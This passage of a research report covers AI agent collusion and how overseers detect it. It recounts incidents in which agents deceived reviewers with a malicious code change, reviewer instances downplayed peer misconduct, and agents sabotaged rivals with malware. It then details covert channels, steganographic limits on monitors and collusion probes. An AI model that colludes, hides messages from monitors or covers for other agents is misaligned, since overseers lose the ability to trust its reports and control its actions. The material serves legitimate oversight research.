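As in OpenAI's tests, the conditions were unusually permissive. AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse. It had no monitor for watching the test live, and discovered the activity through a general security alert. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, although others misbehaved with the right instructions.

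AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. It did establish that an agent can pass help to later agents through a public website. Running agents one at a time therefore does not isolate them if they can leave something where later agents can find it.

### Agents that judge or stop one another

Oversight by AI depends on agents being willing to report or shut down other agents. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it tested sometimes misbehaved to protect another model, which is a reason to doubt that willingness. The Hugging Face investigation is a different kind of evidence, because METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, including many from other instances of Sol.

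METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to private code under a harmless description. The Sol instance that summarized the case did not make the deception clear. A second instance, asked to review the same behaviour, wrote that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

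The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they could not rule it out. They also found ordinary mistakes in its work, such as a lot of missing data in an early chart, so a lenient summary may reflect poor judgement rather than loyalty to another agent. The effect on an overseer who relies on that summary can be the same in both cases.

AI agents can also be hostile to one another. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several Claude agents conflicting goals in a shared codebase, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut down their rivals, and some sabotaged them with increasingly aggressive malware. Models from the same developer do not always take one another's side. The agents in the Hugging Face case could all benefit from the same discovery, but in Anthropic's experiment one agent's success meant another's failure.

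This supports the idea behind debate, that opposed goals can keep AI systems from colluding. But it also shows that agents with opposed goals may attack each other instead of arguing before a judge.

### Coordination without a plan

A large group can act together even if no agent intends to form a coalition, simply because agents copy one another. Suppose each instance of a model breaks a rule on its own initiative 5% of the time, and otherwise does so only after seeing at least three others break it. The chance that enough instances start to set off all the rest depends on how many are running:

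| Instances that can see one another | Expected to break the rule unprompted | Chance that all end up breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |

A developer who tested this model alone would find that it followed the rule 95% of the time, but in a group of 100, all the instances would probably break it. The change is sudden because the instances share weights and therefore have the same threshold for copying others. Anderson argues that such "sudden turns" could be dangerous even if no agent has a lasting hidden goal. Anderson also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate.

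The Hugging Face attack looked somewhat like this example. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one of them showed that a method worked. But the discovery also made the attack more promising for every agent, so many might have joined without seeing others do it. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% therefore comes from a partly self-selected group. If OpenAI was running 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them.

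Agents may also learn to act together during training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this habit carried over to situations where the tool was unavailable. In training records, it found rare cases in which training had reinforced agents' use of improvised channels. During one training run, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, became much more common.

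If this explanation is right, developers may be able to reduce the problem by changing how they train agents to cooperate. Anderson would find this explanation less worrying than one in which models had learned collusion as a general strategy for achieving their goals. The AISI case does not settle the question, because it mainly involved an Anthropic model and Anderson could not confirm whether Anthropic trains its models to work together in the same way.

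## What limits on communication can and cannot guarantee

An overseer may try to prevent collusion by limiting what agents can send one another, which is one of the measures Eric Drexler relies on. Computer scientists have studied how to enforce such limits since the 1970s, when they worried that a program might leak its user's data.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program owned by someone else. The owner must receive a copy of the bill but should learn nothing about the data, and the confinement problem is how to ensure this. A customer can see bad work and complain, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

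The bill can leak data. If the customer would accept any of 1,024 amounts, the service's choice of amount can carry up to 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024), enough to answer ten yes-or-no questions. Twelve monthly bills could carry 120 bits. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that stopping it completely would take stronger measures.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for things that were not meant to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on how busy the computer is. He called the bill a legitimate channel. Under the broader definition used here, a bill that carries customer data is also a covert channel, because its designer did not intend it to carry that data.

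He considered three ways to deal with leaks:

- Total isolation forbids the program to contact any other program. This is sufficient but impractical, because even a routine request to the operating system can carry information.
- Masking lets the customer determine everything that leaves the program, including the bill. The owner can refuse the job if the price is wrong, just as a supplier can refuse a purchase order.
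- The cheapest option is to accept some leakage and limit its amount.

A confined program must also keep no information from one job to the next, and any untrusted program it uses must be confined too.

Masking works for a bill if the customer can calculate the right price. It is much harder to apply to an agent's written work, because a customer who could specify every word of a report would not need an agent to write it. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a customer who can check only that a bill is roughly plausible. That customer's only remaining guarantee is that the total leak cannot exceed the most hidden information each bill can carry multiplied by the number of bills.

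Even that limit requires the designer to find every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could do so rigorously in a moderately complex system.

### Why a slow channel can still be dangerous

A channel's capacity is the highest average rate at which it can carry information reliably over a long period. A 1,000-bit record takes about 17 minutes to leak at one bit per second and almost three years at one bit per day.

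Closing a channel completely often makes a system less reliable. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a payroll system with two programs. One holds confidential pay data, and the other resets everyone's hours at the end of the week. The second program should wait for the first to confirm that it has calculated the pay, but the first could leak confidential data by varying when it confirms. Without the confirmation, the second program cannot tell whether its request arrived and may erase the hours too early. Moskowitz and Kang argue that designers of many practical high-security systems can never eliminate covert channels entirely.

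They also show that capacity can be a misleading measure of danger. In one of their examples, the first bit takes one tick of the clock to send, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2^*n* − 1 ticks, so the average rate is:

*n* / (2^*n* − 1)

This rate approaches zero as *n* grows, so the channel has zero capacity. Yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. A channel that carried 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards would also have zero capacity. Moskowitz and Kang propose judging channels partly by the length and accuracy of the short messages they can carry.

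How much a leak matters depends on what the system protects. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak would compromise. A system protecting a password is of the first kind, and one protecting a film library is of the second.

Unlike many other oversight guarantees, a limit on leakage holds whatever the sender wants and however many agents plan the message together, because it is a property of the channel. But the overseer has to limit total leakage and not just each agent's share, as with the purchasing agents' budgets. If each agent can leak one bit a day, 1,000 agents could leak a 1,000-bit record in a day by each sending a different bit.

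### The limit on detecting hidden messages

An overseer who cannot close a channel may try to monitor it. The standard model of this is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons formulated in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads all their letters and will put them in solitary confinement if he finds a hidden message, so they have to hide that they are exchanging secrets at all.

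According to Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, Simmons used the story to interest academics in a problem from nuclear arms control that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report certain facts, such as the number of missiles, without revealing others, such as their location. Even a small leak could have revealed a missile's location, since ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

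Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes message *m*, and let *Q*(*m*) be the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The divergence between the two, in bits, is:

*ε* = the sum over all messages *m* of *P*(*m*) × log₂(*P*(*m*) / *Q*(*m*))

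The divergence is zero if both kinds of sender write any given message with the same probability, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. For example, suppose innocent messages are equally likely to be short or long, while 68% of messages with hidden content are short. If nothing else distinguishes them, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.68) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.32), or about 0.1 bits.

Now suppose the warden must never accuse an innocent prisoner. He can then flag only messages that an innocent sender would never write. Let *β* be his miss rate, the share of messages with hidden content that he fails to flag. All innocent messages fall into the unflagged group, as does a share *β* of the others. Sorting messages into two groups cannot make the two kinds of sender easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the groups is at most *ε*:

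log₂(1/*β*) ≤ *ε*, which means *β* ≥ 2^(−*ε*)

With *ε* = 0.1, the warden misses at least 93% of hidden messages if he judges each one separately. He can do better by judging many together. If a prisoner hides something in every letter and the letters are statistically independent, their divergences add up, and the lowest possible miss rate after *n* letters is 2^(−*nε*). After 50 letters it is 2^(−5), or about 3%. These are the lowest possible miss rates without false alarms:

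| Messages judged together | *ε* = 0.1 per message | *ε* = 0.01 per message | *ε* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| 50 | 3% | 71% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |

If the divergence is zero, a prisoner hiding a message writes exactly as an innocent one would. The warden will therefore flag the same share of guilty prisoners as innocent ones, even with more letters, more computing power or a cleverer test. Cachin shows that such perfect concealment is possible for some kinds of innocent text.

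### What a monitor can achieve in practice

A bound of 3% does not mean that a monitor will catch the other 97%. In the example with short and long messages, a monitor that allows no false alarms catches nobody, because an innocent sender could write any sequence by chance, even 50 short messages in a row.

A monitor that accepts some false alarms can count each agent's short messages. If it flags any agent that sends at least 32 short messages out of 50, it catches about 78% of the agents that hide something in every message. It also flags about 3% of innocent agents, or about 32 in every 1,000. Cachin's analysis shows that for any fixed false-alarm rate, the best test's miss rate falls exponentially with the number of messages, at a rate that approaches *ε* bits per message.

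For a single message, false alarms help less. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies the prisoners' problem to agents that work for different companies and uses a standard bound:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(*ε*/2)

Here *ε* is measured in nats, so 0.1 bits is about 0.069. A monitor that judges messages one by one, with a 1% false-alarm rate, can detect at most 20% of hidden messages.

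Ghanem points out that no company can look inside another's models, and each may see only some of the messages. Missing messages make the test much weaker. In the earlier example, a monitor that sees only 10 of the 50 messages cannot get its miss rate below 50% without false alarms. The limit is 3% if it sees them all.

The figures for many messages are also calculated for an agent that hides something in every message. If only one of the 50 messages contains hidden content, the total divergence is still at most 0.1 bits, and a monitor that raises no false alarms misses at least 93% of such agents even if it reads every message. Long records therefore help most against agents that need to send a lot of information, because colluders that need to send only a little may leave too little evidence however long the monitor watches.

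Cachin warns that the theory depends on an accurate description of innocent messages. Well-encrypted text looks like random digits, so it would be undetectable among people who normally exchanged random digits, but no warden would let prisoners send such letters. An overseer can similarly restrict what counts as a normal message, though a stricter format may make it harder for agents to do their work.

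Nobody has an exact description of how an honest AI agent writes, so a monitor has to estimate it from examples, and the estimate may be wrong or out of date. Colluding agents also need a good model of innocent text to imitate it, but instances of one model have an advantage if the innocent text also comes from that model.

The theory also covers only a monitor that reads messages without changing them. An overseer who rewrites messages may disrupt a hidden one, but Schroeder de Witt cites evidence that even simple rewriting can make agents considerably less useful. Cryptographic results show that, under certain assumptions, a hidden message can be practically undetectable to any monitor with realistic computing power, even if the divergence is not zero.

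### When one bit does most of the harm

Detection matters less if the amount that can leak is too small to be dangerous. Schroeder de Witt argues that a small leak is often less safe than it seems when the sender and receiver are agents that can reason about what to leak. The note calls this the strategic confinement problem.

A medical record might contain 1,000 bits, one of which shows whether the patient has a certain disease. Revealing the diagnosis would cost the patient $100,000, and revealing anything else would do no harm. The overseer has limited the leak to one bit, or 0.1% of the record. If a faulty program leaks a bit at random, it reveals the diagnosis one time in 1,000, for an average loss of $100. An agent that understands the record can send the diagnosis every time, for an average loss of $100,000. Both stay within the one-bit limit, so the overseer can infer almost nothing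 about the harm from the limit alone.

The receiver must know which question the bit answers. The agents could agree on this beforehand, or both could recognise the diagnosis as the most valuable fact in the record, which would make it a Schelling point. Either way, they do not need the channel to choose the question. The harmful fact may also be a summary that appears nowhere in the record, such as whether someone is likely to default on a loan.

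A single bit can also tell agents when to act. If the ten purchasing agents already expect one another to use the same worthless supplier and are waiting for a signal to start, one bit is enough to cost the firm $10,000. Proofs with isolated provers are just as sensitive to small leaks. In the triangle game, the first prover only has to reveal which of three corners it was asked about, which takes fewer than two bits per round.

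### Conditions that connect leakage to harm

A limit on leakage can still support a claim about harm. Schroeder de Witt argues that the designer must establish at least one of three further facts:

- The sender is not strategic, so it does not choose what to leak for its effect.
- The sender and receiver have too little in common for a harmful fact to stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to report something.

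A simple program whose code the designer can inspect may meet the first condition. It is harder to certify that an AI agent does, because nobody has a complete specification of what a trained model will do. The second condition is especially doubtful for instances of one model, because they are likely to find the same facts important.

The third condition can be very strict. A fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. If a disease affects 1% of patients, whether a patient has it has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because a sender who reports on many patients at once can do little more than list the few who have it. The overseer would therefore have to reduce the leak to less than 0.08 bits per patient.

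Even this may not be enough, because a channel that cannot carry the whole answer may still carry enough information for a good guess. If a fact is equally likely to be true or false and the channel can carry half a bit per person, the receiver could still guess correctly up to 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that limiting harm requires the channel to carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which is a safer version of the condition.

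Ordinary capacity limits work much better when harm is spread over many bits. Suppose a database holds 1,000 separate facts, each worth $100 to a competitor, and no summary of them is worth more than the facts it draws on. Leaking one bit then costs the firm at most about $100, and leaking ten bits at most about $1,000. A strategic agent gains little by choosing carefully which bits to leak, because no choice is much worse for the firm than any other.

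### How much the argument changes

The strategic confinement argument is conceptual, and Schroeder de Witt reports no experiments. The single bit is a worst case that requires a short, damaging fact, a receiver who knows what the signal means, and a sender inclined to leak it. The note cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without being told to, so a sender and receiver could plausibly share an understanding of the signal, but the studies do not show how often agents would use it to leak secrets.

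Parts of this problem were already known. Moskowitz and Kang had shown with examples that a low capacity does not protect a short secret, and other researchers had measured leaks by their value to an attacker. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges the research on valuing leaks and claims only to reinterpret the confinement problem. A dishonest programmer could have written Lampson's service to leak the most damaging fact in the data. With AI agents, nobody needs to plan this in advance, because the agents can work out which fact matters most in data that no programmer has seen.

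Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as agents become more capable. Better models would help overseers too, but mainly to find channels and reduce the channels' capacity, which does not necessarily reduce harm. This prediction is less certain than the basic argument, because an overseer could also use a better model to identify the most damaging facts and keep them away from the agents.

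Limits on communication also remain useful against complicated plans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could not have divided their work by exchanging only a few bits, and a strict limit might have left each agent with only the ideas it could find alone.

Simple plans need much less communication, so Schroeder de Witt suggests designing systems that limit harm even if some hidden communication gets through. The purchasing firm's $5,000 cap on total spending does this, because it holds however much the agents communicate.

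## Detecting a group of colluding agents

An overseer who cannot prevent collusion may still be able to detect it. A colluding group is harder to detect than a single adversary, because each member may look almost normal and the overseer rarely knows how many members there are.

### Testing agents separately or together

Suppose a monitor gives each of five agents a suspicion score. Honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Colluding raises an agent's score by 1. The overseer accepts a false alarm for 1% of honest groups.

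One method checks each agent separately and raises an alarm if any score is high enough. Its threshold has to be strict. If each honest agent had a 1% chance of setting off the alarm, almost 5% of honest groups would do so. To keep the group's rate at 1%, the threshold must be about 2.88, and a colluder's score exceeds that only 3% of the time. Another method adds up the scores and raises an alarm if the total is above 5.2. The chance of catching the coalition depends on its size:

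| Colluding agents | Each agent tested separately | Sum of all five scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 8% |
| 3 | 9% | 16% |
| 4 | 12% | 30% |
| 5 | 14% | 46% |

When all five agents collude, their small increases add up while the random variation partly cancels out. The four honest scores add only noise if there is a single colluder. Signal strength also matters. If a lone colluder's score rose by 3 instead of 1, separate tests would catch it 55% of the time, while a test on the sum would catch it only 16% of the time.

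An overseer who knew which agents to suspect could do better. If agent 1 were the only suspect, the best test would ignore the other four and catch it 9% of the time. No single test is best both for this case and for all five agents. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) say in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that they know of no test that is best against every possible coalition, and think it likely that none exists. The number of possible coalitions also grows quickly, from 1,013 groups of two or more among ten agents to more than a million among twenty.

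### Reading a model's activations

A monitor that reads messages may find nothing if agents hide their signals well, but the agents still have to process those signals. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. In Qwen3-32B, one of the open-weight models in these studies, each list has 5,120 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Researchers collect activations from agents they have labelled as colluding or honest, and the simplest kind of probe learns a weight for each number. It then scores a new agent like this:

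score = *d*₁*z*₁ + *d*₂*z*₂ + … + *d*ₘ*z*ₘ

Here the *z* values are the agent's activations, adjusted to a common scale, and the *d* values are the weights. A high score means that the activations resemble those of the colluders in the training examples. The probe learns whatever separates the colluders from the other agents in those examples, which may not be the collusion itself.

### Combining the scores

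Rose and colleagues propose a framework called HELIOS for combining evidence from several agents into one number for the group. They compared five ways of doing this, mostly in groups of four agents with two colluders:

- Peak Suspicion is the highest score in the group.
- Deception Split is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- The Asymmetry Probe combines Deception Split with the average score and two measures of how widely the scores vary.
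- Sorted Concatenation ranks the agents by score and applies a classifier to all their activations together.
- Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the scores.

Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1. Peak Suspicion is 2.1 and Deception Split is 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9. If an unusual task raised every score by 2, Peak Suspicion would rise to 4.1 and might cause a false alarm, while Deception Split would stay at 1.9. But the subtraction would hide a coalition of all four agents, since none would stand out from the rest.

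Deception Split assumes that exactly two agents collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, avoid this assumption with a scan statistic, a method first used to find unusual regions on a map. For each possible coalition *C*, they calculate:

(average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/members + 1/outsiders)

The method flags the coalition with the highest result as the suspect. With scores of 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, the result is 0.89 for the first agent alone, 1.46 for the first two, 2.19 for the first three and 1.34 for the first four, so the method flags the first three. It is fast because the agents with the highest scores always form the best coalition of any given size.

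A monitor can also combine evidence over time. HELIOS includes a method in which the monitor starts with 1 point and in effect bets on collusion in every round, multiplying its points by a number that averages at most 1 if the agents are honest. With honest agents, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, so the monitor can check after every round and raise an alarm at 100 points. If collusion doubled the total each round, the alarm would come after seven rounds. Rose and colleagues have not yet tested this method at scale.

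### Results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench with three kinds of task:

- In Core, four agents form a committee and choose between two options, such as which patient should receive a liver. Two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option and can plan in a private channel that the monitor cannot see. There are 50 scenarios.
- Transfer has six other settings, including code review, stock recommendations and news reporting.
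- In Stego, one blackjack player counts cards and tells a partner through ordinary table talk when to bet more. The pair invents a new code for each of 20 games.

The researchers trained probes on Core and applied them to the other tasks without retraining. On Core, every model reached an AUROC of 1.00, where AUROC is the chance that a random colluding group scores above a random honest one. On the other tasks, the results depended on how they combined the evidence. These are the lowest and highest AUROCs among the five methods:

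| Model | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 to 0.93 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 to 0.72 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on hidden signals for every model. But an overseer has to choose a method before knowing which will work best. For GPT-OSS, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 on the blackjack games, while Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

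A detector can also have a high AUROC but a poor detection rate when false alarms must be rare. On Llama's Transfer tasks, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught only 38% of colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If ten groups in 1,000 were colluding, it would catch about four and also flag about ten honest groups. This estimate is rough because there were at most 36 honest Transfer runs. Mohsin and Rahman point out that with so few runs, a 1% false-alarm rate means no false alarms.

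Collusion on the Transfer tasks was harder to detect in larger groups. With eight agents instead of four, Qwen's AUROCs fell to between 0.42 and 0.74, depending on the method and the number of colluders. They stayed close to 1.00 on the blackjack games.

### What a reader of the conversation can find

Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* highlights the contrast between probes and an AI judge that reads the table talk. Claude Sonnet 5, told only to look for suspicious behaviour, flagged every game, honest or not. The judge's performance depended heavily on what it knew, as these results from Rose and colleagues show:

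| Judge | Colluding games flagged (of 20) | Honest games flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guidance | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no guidance | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples from Core | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with examples of blackjack collusion | 20 | 0 |

The conversations therefore contain evidence, but a reader has to know what to look for. Rose and colleagues consider the judge given examples from Core the fairest comparison, because the probes were trained on the same task.

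The bets also provided useful evidence of collusion. The partner's bets had an average correlation of 0.42 with the card count, while other players' bets had a correlation close to zero. An overseer could have found this by comparing bets with cards, without reading any activations. Nakamura and colleagues' regret measure also uses results instead of words, but it needs an exact scoring rule for the task.

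### Collusion that nobody instructed

In NARCBench, the colluders have instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on a task adapted from Shi and colleagues, in which two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds. A software bug prevented the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, but they still approved each other's work in 229 of 480 rounds.

The probes were much less successful here. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three methods were close to 0.5. Claude Sonnet 5 found only two of the 229 cases in which an agent stated its reasons for colluding.

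It is unclear how much of this was collusion. Rose and colleagues say that the agents may have approved the work through poor judgement rather than deliberately. If so, a probe for collusion would have had little to find, and its low score would not be a failure. The approvals would still harm an overseer who relied on them.

A second test recreated part of the Hugging Face incident, with agents that could share solutions on a message board. In 1,152 runs, only four agents posted a solution after reading a request for help. The AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, but four cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

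Activations are not always better evidence of collusion than text. Mohsin and Rahman tested their activation probe on collusion that Shi and colleagues had recorded among agents who were not instructed to collude. The probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly.

### Scoring before the vote

High scores on a benchmark are also weak evidence if a monitor can achieve them without detecting collusion. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with 2,500 committee episodes that reused NARCBench's scenarios, and 1,476 episodes in which a board reviewed a code change. The groups had three to eight members, and most were instances of Qwen3-14B. The researchers also created agents that resembled colluders in some way:

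- Refusers received the same secret instruction as colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to follow it.
- Honest coordinators had a private channel and a legitimate reason to use it.
- Other agents openly favoured the colluders' option or faced open pressure to choose it because of its cost.

If a benchmark counts collusion only when every colluder votes for the chosen option, a monitor that sees the vote can find successful collusion by checking whether anyone voted for that option. This rule had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. The AUROC of AI judges fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote.

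Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scores Core after the vote. The latest version of the NARCBench paper is inconsistent on this point, because one passage describes activations from the three discussion rounds and another describes activations from the final vote. Either way, Core counts only runs in which both colluders voted as instructed, so it may leave out less determined colluders.

To avoid both problems, Mohsin and Rahman scored every attempt, successful or not, before the vote. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they found:

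| Monitor | Committee attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that checks the votes | 0% |
| Probe trained by NARCBench's method | 6% |
| AI judges reading the discussion | 10% and 25% |
| Classifiers trained on the agents' messages | 18% and 20% |
| Probe trained with refusers and other honest agents as innocent examples | 86% |

### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

Mohsin and Rahman found that the probe that caught 86% of attempts, which seems far better than the rest, relied mostly on the instruction to collude. In earlier tests, every colluder had been given this instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well by recognising it, even if the probe could not tell whether an agent meant to follow it.

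A probe trained with NARCBench's method could not distinguish refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

The stronger probe did separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' instructions contained an extra sentence about their refusal, and the probe could have learned to detect that sentence. To test this, the researchers had the model process the agents' public messages again without the instructions or private messages, and the AUROC fell to 0.61. It also fell in repeat tests, though less sharply, to 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B.

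Part of the fall may have occurred because the text was unlike anything in the probe's training. In another test that avoids this objection, some agents received the colluders' instructions but neither made a private deal nor voted for the chosen option. The probe still flagged 59% of these cases, compared with 90% when agents did act and 5% when agents refused. Most of its alarms therefore depended on what the agents had been told.

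Surface features alone can separate colluders from ordinary honest agents. A classifier that used only message length, speaking position, number of messages and group size did this with an AUROC of 0.88. Its AUROC fell to 0.54 when it had to separate colluders from refusers.

An overseer may still want to know that someone has told its agents to collude, whether or not they agree to. If it can read the agents' instructions, it can check them directly. A probe is more useful when the instruction is hidden, for example in a document an attacker has tampered with. But nobody told the agents in the Hugging Face incident to work together, so a detector that mainly recognises instructions might have missed them.

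### Attempts that leave no public trace

Mohsin and Rahman also questioned comparisons between probes and monitors that read conversations. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. To estimate how much any reader could learn from the agents' public positions, they labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on the complete record. The classifier caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

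This estimate covers only the positions agents took, and the monitors that read tone and wording did somewhat better. But the probe's large lead came mainly from information those monitors did not have. Attempts without public support for the chosen option tended to fail and made up only 19% of the successful attempts, so monitors that read the discussion had more evidence in the cases that did the most harm.

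### Agents that choose for themselves

To look for the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but told them the choice was theirs. Under a loose definition, 1,802 agents colluded and 560 refused. All had the same instructions, so a probe could not learn to separate the two groups by recognising the instruction.

This probe did carry over to the earlier test. With the instructions removed, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the probe trained on instructed colluders. The activations therefore contain some evidence of the decision.

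That evidence is too weak for a reliable alarm. The probe initially caught 19% of committee attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Training it on more kinds of honest agents raised the share caught to 45%, but adding more examples of colluding agents did not help. The worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, probably because the probe had partly learned to detect any private agreement.

### Goals trained into the weights

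Agents may also collude because of their training, in which case their prompts contain no instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman imitated this by training a copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the secret instructions removed. All agents in the group had the same honest prompt. In a pilot, agents trained this way voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while agents trained on honest coordinators' replies never did.

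The probe trained on instructed colluders separated these agents from the honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995, and 0.991 on messages written before any of them had publicly argued for the chosen option. Recognising an instruction cannot explain this result. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probe mainly detects an active goal to collude that the agent has not refused, whatever the source of that goal.

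But the ranking did not produce a usable alarm. At the threshold set on earlier honest groups, the probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of groups with honestly trained agents and 28% of groups that used the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the groups with the goal. The probes may also have recognised the style of the colluders' training replies instead of a goal. The test covered ten scenarios and one trained copy of the colluding model.

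An overseer would have to recalibrate the detection threshold on groups of honest agents. This may be difficult if training has given every instance of a model the same disposition to collude, because the overseer couldn't then safely treat any instance as honest.

### Naming the coalition and resisting evasion

For the stronger probe, pooling the agents' scores did not improve detection. In Mohsin and Rahman's committee test, taking the highest score caught 86% of attempts, and the scan statistic caught 76%. Individual colluders already stood out clearly, so combining weak signals could add little, as in the five-agent example when a lone colluder's score rises by 3.

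The scan was more useful for identifying suspects, and it picked out the exact coalition without being given its size. The probe relied mostly on the instruction, so the scan was largely identifying the agents that had received that instruction.

Warning agents about the monitor made them harder to catch. In a version that summed the evidence from all suspects, the detection rate fell from 87% to 71% when agents knew a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55% when colluders were also told to avoid detection. Most scores shifted downwards, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Rose and colleagues also found only a modest fall in AUROC when agents knew they were being evaluated. Neither study used agents trained to evade a probe, which would be a harder test.

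### Finding a pair without examples of collusion

Probes need examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) presents J-PACT, a method that works without such examples. It relies on a technique that translates a model's activations into words the model is disposed to say, even if it never writes them. J-PACT looks for words that two agents share but the rest of the group does not.

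J-PACT measures the share of an agent's translated activations that each word accounts for. Two agents' overlap on a word is the square root of the product of their shares. J-PACT then subtracts the pair's average overlap with the other agents and sets any negative result to zero. Suppose four agents' shares for "conceal" are 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01. The first two agents have an overlap of √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06 and an average overlap with the others of 0.025, so their result is 0.035. If all four agents had the same share, every pair's result would be zero.

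J-PACT averages these results over words, layers and rounds, and the highest-scoring pair becomes the suspect. These are the average AUROCs across four open-weight models:

| | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on labelled collusion | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |

On Core, J-PACT improved from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three. When it detected collusion at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the pair it chose was either the two colluders or the two honest agents in 99% of Core runs and all Stego runs, compared with 33% by chance. It cannot distinguish the colluding pair from the honest one, because in a group of four each pair can be compared only with the other. An investigator still has to examine all four agents, but knows how they are paired.

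The words found in the agents' activations can also help an investigator. Before replying, 86 of 100 colluders run on DeepSeek-V4-Flash had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their most strongly active, but only 33 did when the same agents had honest instructions. In the blackjack task, swapping the activations for "hot" and "negative" made the receiver read 57% of low counts as high, compared with 2% without the swap. The receiver was therefore using these activations to decode the signal.

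Mohsin and Rahman did not test J-PACT, but some of their criticisms apply to it. Colluders in NARCBench share a secret instruction and a private conversation, and J-PACT is designed to find this kind of difference. Two refusers, or two honest agents with a confidential assignment, might stand out for the same reason. Molinari and Bettineschi tested neither case. They also did not report how many attempts J-PACT catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or test it on collusion that arose without instructions. The problem with votes seems less serious, because J-PACT's Core score comes from the three discussion rounds.

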